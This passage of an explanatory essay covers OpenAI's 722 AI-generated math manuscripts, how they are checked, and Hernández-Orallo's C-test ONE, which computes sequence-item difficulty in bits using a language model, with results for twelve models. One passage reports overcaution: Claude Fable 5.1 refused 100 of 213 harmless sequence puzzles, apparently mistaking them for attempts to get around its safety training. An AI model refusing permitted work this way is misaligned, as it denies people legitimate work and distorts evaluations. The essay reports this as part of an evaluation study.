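A proof can also be correct but hard to understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, a critic might defeat such a proof by calling it obscure, whereas how hard a proof is to read doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it.

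A valid proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did alone. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the theorem is still true, but the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, expanding these evaluations after the model's performance on existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported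 that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

The rest depend on people finding errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. A sign error is a good example of a witness, because a reader can confirm it by checking one line, without judging the whole manuscript.

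Independent checks have covered only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result, and the model's output described the manuscript as a serious hallucination. Without a specific error that someone can check, this output is weak evidence against the result.

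Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but we can't treat this as the error rate because nobody outside OpenAI has checked most of the manuscripts. A random sample would be more informative. If experts fully checked 50 randomly chosen results without Lean proofs and found five to be wrong, the error rate among all such results would probably be between 3% and 22%. As OpenAI formalises more manuscripts, it could also report how many contain errors, though the easiest to formalise may not be typical.

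The model's success rate can't be calculated from the collection, even if every result is correct. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family can contain several results, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve. Other researchers could then test another model on the whole set and compare the two. Several mathematicians suspect that the model proposed some of the problems, in which case its success rate would also depend on which problems it chose.

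Even a complete list of the problems with verified solutions would not show how hard the problems were. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one of the claimed solutions is to a question from the 1940s. Hundreds of specialists may have tried and failed to answer such a question, or only a few people may have worked on it.

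## Test items whose difficulty is computed

A person who starts from the answer can set a problem that she couldn't solve herself. She chooses a rule, uses it to generate a sequence, shows the first few terms and asks for the next ones. For example, she might ask what comes after yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule is to write each month backwards, keep the first three letters and add the term's position, so the next term is enu6. Anyone who knows the rule can check an answer in seconds, but someone who sees only the five terms has to work back to the rule. Computer scientists call this kind of task an *inverse problem*.

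If the 30 hard problems for Systems A and B were of this kind, the grader would already have the answers and could give the systems their true scores. She still wouldn't know how hard the problems were. If nobody could solve them, she couldn't measure their difficulty by how many people succeeded or how long they took. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) instead calculates the difficulty from the rule, in a test he calls C-test ONE.

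### Levin complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to list them. No method can calculate this number for every sequence. The number also does not depend on how long the program takes to run.

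In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes running time:

Levin complexity = the lowest value, over all programs that produce the sequence, of [length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)]

The logarithm comes from a way of searching for the program. The searcher runs every possible program side by side and gives shorter ones more of the time, so that a 40-bit program gets a share of 1/2⁴⁰. If that program needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, the search will finish running it after about 2⁴⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ steps. The complexity is the logarithm of this number, 40 + 10 = 50 bits. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 60-bit problem could take 1,024 times as long as a 50-bit one. This is an upper limit, and a solver with a good hunch may need far less time.

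### The first C-test and universal intelligence

Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin complexity in the original C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Its items were letter series like those in IQ tests, and the programs that generated them ran on a very simple imaginary computer. Legg and Veness report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The C-test's computer also had no knowledge of the world, so a series of months would have needed a program that spelled them all out, although most people find the months easy.

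*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, applied related ideas to systems that act. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and score a system π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the reward that the system can expect to earn in it. The sum covers all computable environments, so the measure doesn't need human performance as a reference. But nobody can calculate it exactly, and the weights shrink rapidly as complexity increases. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 50 bits has a weight of about one in a quadrillion, so mastering a very complex environment would add almost nothing to a system's score. Hernández-Orallo objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate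 the score. He instead measures the complexity of an item's solution, and uses it as the item's difficulty rather than as a weight.

### A language model as the reference machine

In C-test ONE, a language model replaces the simple computer. A program is a description in words or code, such as "Month names reversed", and the model runs it by reading it, reasoning and writing out the terms. The model used to compute the items' difficulty is called the *reference machine*. The main one is Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and is much weaker than the best current models.

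Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, because 8 is 2³, and the costs of the tokens in a description add up. The difficulty of an item is then

the lowest value of [cost of the description, given the terms shown + log₂(tokens used to run it)]

over all descriptions from which the model produces the right continuation. A 40-bit rule that takes 1,024 tokens to run therefore has a difficulty of 50 bits.

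The months item comes very close to this. Without a description, Qwen3-14B didn't identify the months. Given "nth month", it produced four of the next 20 terms, and given "Month names reversed", it produced all 20. The second description doesn't mention the three letters or the numbers because the five terms already show them. It takes 39.5 bits, and the 1,792 tokens the model used to run it add 10.8 bits, for a total difficulty of 50.3 bits. If the model can continue a sequence without a description, the description adds zero bits, and the easiest items have a difficulty of about 8 bits.

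### Ruling out rival answers

Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of terms, so a test maker needs a reason to call one continuation correct. Hernández-Orallo gives the letter series a, b, b, c, c as an example of a bad item. If the rule is to write the nth letter n times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write one a and then each later letter twice, the next letter is d. Neither rule is clearly simpler. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable, because every short rule that fits it continues with b.

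He calls an item *unquestionable* if no rule of about the same complexity as the simplest one gives a different continuation. For Qwen3-14B, "about the same" means within 20.6 bits, the fewest bits needed to add an exception. This prevents people from defending any answer they like with "the same rule, except for the next term". Showing more terms also removes rival rules, because a rule that merely lists the terms gets longer.

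This check measures the length of each rule in bits, as written for a reader who hasn't seen the sequence. Otherwise "repeat the terms above" would take almost no bits and would compete with every rule. The shortest full rule for the months item took 128.3 bits, so a rival had to take 148.9 bits or fewer to compete. The shortest rival took 159.5 bits, so five terms were enough.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules and most of the rivals. Of 151 items, 107 were valid, meaning that Gemini got the same sequence when it reran the rule. Of these, 71 were unquestionable under Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo *certified* an item if Qwen3-14B could also produce the continuation from some description, and 51 items passed.

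Three of those 51 had a simpler reading that the search for rivals missed. In one, the rule used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five numbers shown were all below 10, so nothing suggested dropping a digit. A solver who later wrote 13 instead of 3 arguably had the better answer. People can spot such items when several models agree on the same "wrong" continuation. If only one system saw the better rule, its answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Hernández-Orallo suggests adding the reference machine's own unaided continuation to the rivals, but this would catch only the readings that a weak model can find.

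The preference for simple rules is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The principle is easier to defend in a sequence test because it is used there to define the correct answer, not to make predictions about the world.

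### How twelve models did

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve language models, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model made three attempts at each item, and an attempt counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
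| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67). The difficulties came from Qwen3-14B, which wasn't one of the twelve models, so they didn't depend on which items those models failed.

Simpler measures did almost as well. Leaving out the running time gave a correlation of −0.78, and counting the characters in the simplest full rule gave −0.70. The results are therefore evidence that rules with longer descriptions are harder to find, but weaker evidence that Levin's formula is the right measure. Hernández-Orallo accepts that running time adds little here, since even a million tokens would add only 20 bits, but he expects it to matter more when systems have to act over many steps.

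A model's ability, in bits, is the difficulty at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 143 bits. Ten of the models also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rank correlation between the two scores was +0.76. The ordinary correlation was +0.87, but with so few models its confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 0.97.

Some failures had little to do with finding rules. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens on 73 of its 213 attempts at the unquestionable items. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213, perhaps because the strange sequences looked like attempts to get around its safety training. Hernández-Orallo then used a version that passes refused requests to another model. That model seems to have supplied about two-fifths of all Fable's replies, so Fable's score partly reflects the other model's performance. Excluding the answers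 still missing from the three Claude models set up this way didn't change the correlation of −0.79.

### The window above GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested. Its fitted chance of success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190-bit range between these two difficulties the "supraintelligence window", because a stronger system could still show its advantage there.

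One item in the window uses the seven coloured balls in snooker and begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours repeat, but each number takes several steps to compute. Brown is the fourth term and the ball is worth 4 points, so the solver multiplies 4 by 4 and squares the result to get 256. The digits add up to 13, adding the position gives 17, and reversing that gives 71. An even result would then be halved. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence when given the full rule, at a difficulty of 303 bits. All twelve models saw 60 terms without the rule, and none of their 36 attempts was correct.

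This item shows that a weak model can help set and check a problem that much stronger models can't solve. But the window contains only ten items, and only four of them are above 250 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at the ten items and solved two of them on most attempts. The confidence interval for the share it can solve runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate could well be above one third. Two systems much better than GPT-5.6 Sol might differ on only a few items. Hernández-Orallo describes the window as "bounded and sparse" and expects a larger set of items to narrow the uncertainty.

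### How far the scale depends on people

Nobody has to solve, time or grade an item to find its difficulty. But people chose to test with sequences, wrote the instructions for Gemini, and produced the text from which Qwen3-14B learned which descriptions are likely. Hernández-Orallo sees the influence of that text as an advantage, because it makes descriptions of familiar things, such as the days of the week, more likely. He acknowledges that the items favour English and Western culture, and suggests using other models for other cultures.

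The bits therefore measure how unlikely a rule is given human writing, or at least given one model's version of it. A 300-bit rule might be obvious to a system with concepts that people lack. The system would still get credit for the right answer, but the bit count wouldn't measure how hard the item was for that system.

The difficulty estimates are also upper bounds, because nobody can try every description. "Months reversed" would have taken 38.0 bits instead of 39.5, but Qwen3-14B never ran it. The error is much larger for two of the ten items above 190 bits, whose descriptions had to spell out lists that Qwen3-14B couldn't recall reliably, such as the building materials of the three little pigs. The six strongest models solved those two items on 78% and 61% of their attempts. Hernández-Orallo answers that more searching can only lower such estimates, and that success rates still fell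 from each difficulty band to the next.

An item can also be far harder than its computed difficulty suggests. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. A rule could name one in a few words and use it to produce terms that look random, so its computed difficulty would be low even though it would be almost impossible to find. Qwen3-14B can't calculate such functions without running code, so none appeared in this test. Hernández-Orallo suggests inspecting any item whose rule has a low computed difficulty that doesn't fall once the terms are visible. He doesn't want to remove items just because no model can solve them, since difficulty would then depend on the test-takers again.

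### Changing the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2014) warned in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that a general definition of performance can lead to virtually any measure, depending on the reference machine. In theory, the complexity of any sequence differs between two machines by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be as large as the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, which may be much larger than the difference in complexity between two test items.

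C-test ONE has two other reference machines, a smaller Qwen model and Phi-4-reasoning, which comes from a different family. They gave different costs and certified different items:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable items | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Certified items | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Correlation between difficulty and success | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.72 |
| Hardest certified item, in bits | 380 | 190 | 187 |

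The months item has a difficulty of 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, but 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning, which both needed the whole rule. Which of two items is harder can also depend on the model. One sequence is a running total based on the daily prayers in Islam, and another is based on the pay grades of American officers. Their difficulties are 12 and 66 bits for Qwen3-14B, but 103 and 8 bits for Phi-4-reasoning.

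Hernández-Orallo replies that the choice of machine hardly affects how the twelve models rank. Their rankings under the three machines had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. This is good evidence for the middle of the scale, where several machines can certify items, but much weaker evidence for the top, because only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits.

He also found that the models' abilities measured with different machines were roughly proportional. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B, for instance, were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. He takes this as support for a *ratio scale*, one with a true zero, on which 100 bits is twice as much as 50. But the ratio depends on taking the logarithm. In search steps, 100 bits is 2⁵⁰ times as much as 50, and the same results fit either description. Bits measure how much more searching a harder item could require, but they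 don't settle Michell's question of whether ability itself is a quantity.

### Finding rules and other abilities

A system could become very good at these sequences without getting better at much else. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a program whose makers had noticed that most IQ questions came in a few formats. According to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the program passed IQ tests by using preset rules for common sequences.

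C-test ONE may have a similar weakness. Of the 107 valid items, 63 involve addition, 50 involve remainders after division and 36 involve adding up digits. Developers could train a model to try these operations first. New items would stop it from memorising answers, but not from learning what kind of rule Gemini tends to write. At the top of the scale, most of the difficulty comes from long chains of arbitrary steps, as in the snooker item. Solving such items would show a remarkable ability to find hidden rules, but scientists looking for patterns in nature can run experiments and use theories about what causes those patterns.

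*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports the criticism that the original C-test is static, because the solver's actions never affect what happens later. Hernández-Orallo agrees that sequences are only a start and proposes small games as the next step. The difficulty of a game would be the complexity of a good strategy for it, so a game with complicated rules but a simple winning strategy would count as easy. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index is an encouraging sign that performance on sequences reflects other abilities, but it covers ten existing models, and researchers would have to check whether it holds for stronger ones.

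The method also requires a known solution. Finding a proof is an inverse problem too, since a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Once somebody has a proof, the method would use it to calculate an upper limit on how hard it was to find. It can't calculate a limit for a question from the 1940s that nobody has answered. If an AI system solved that question, the limit could still be far too high, because a much shorter proof might exist.
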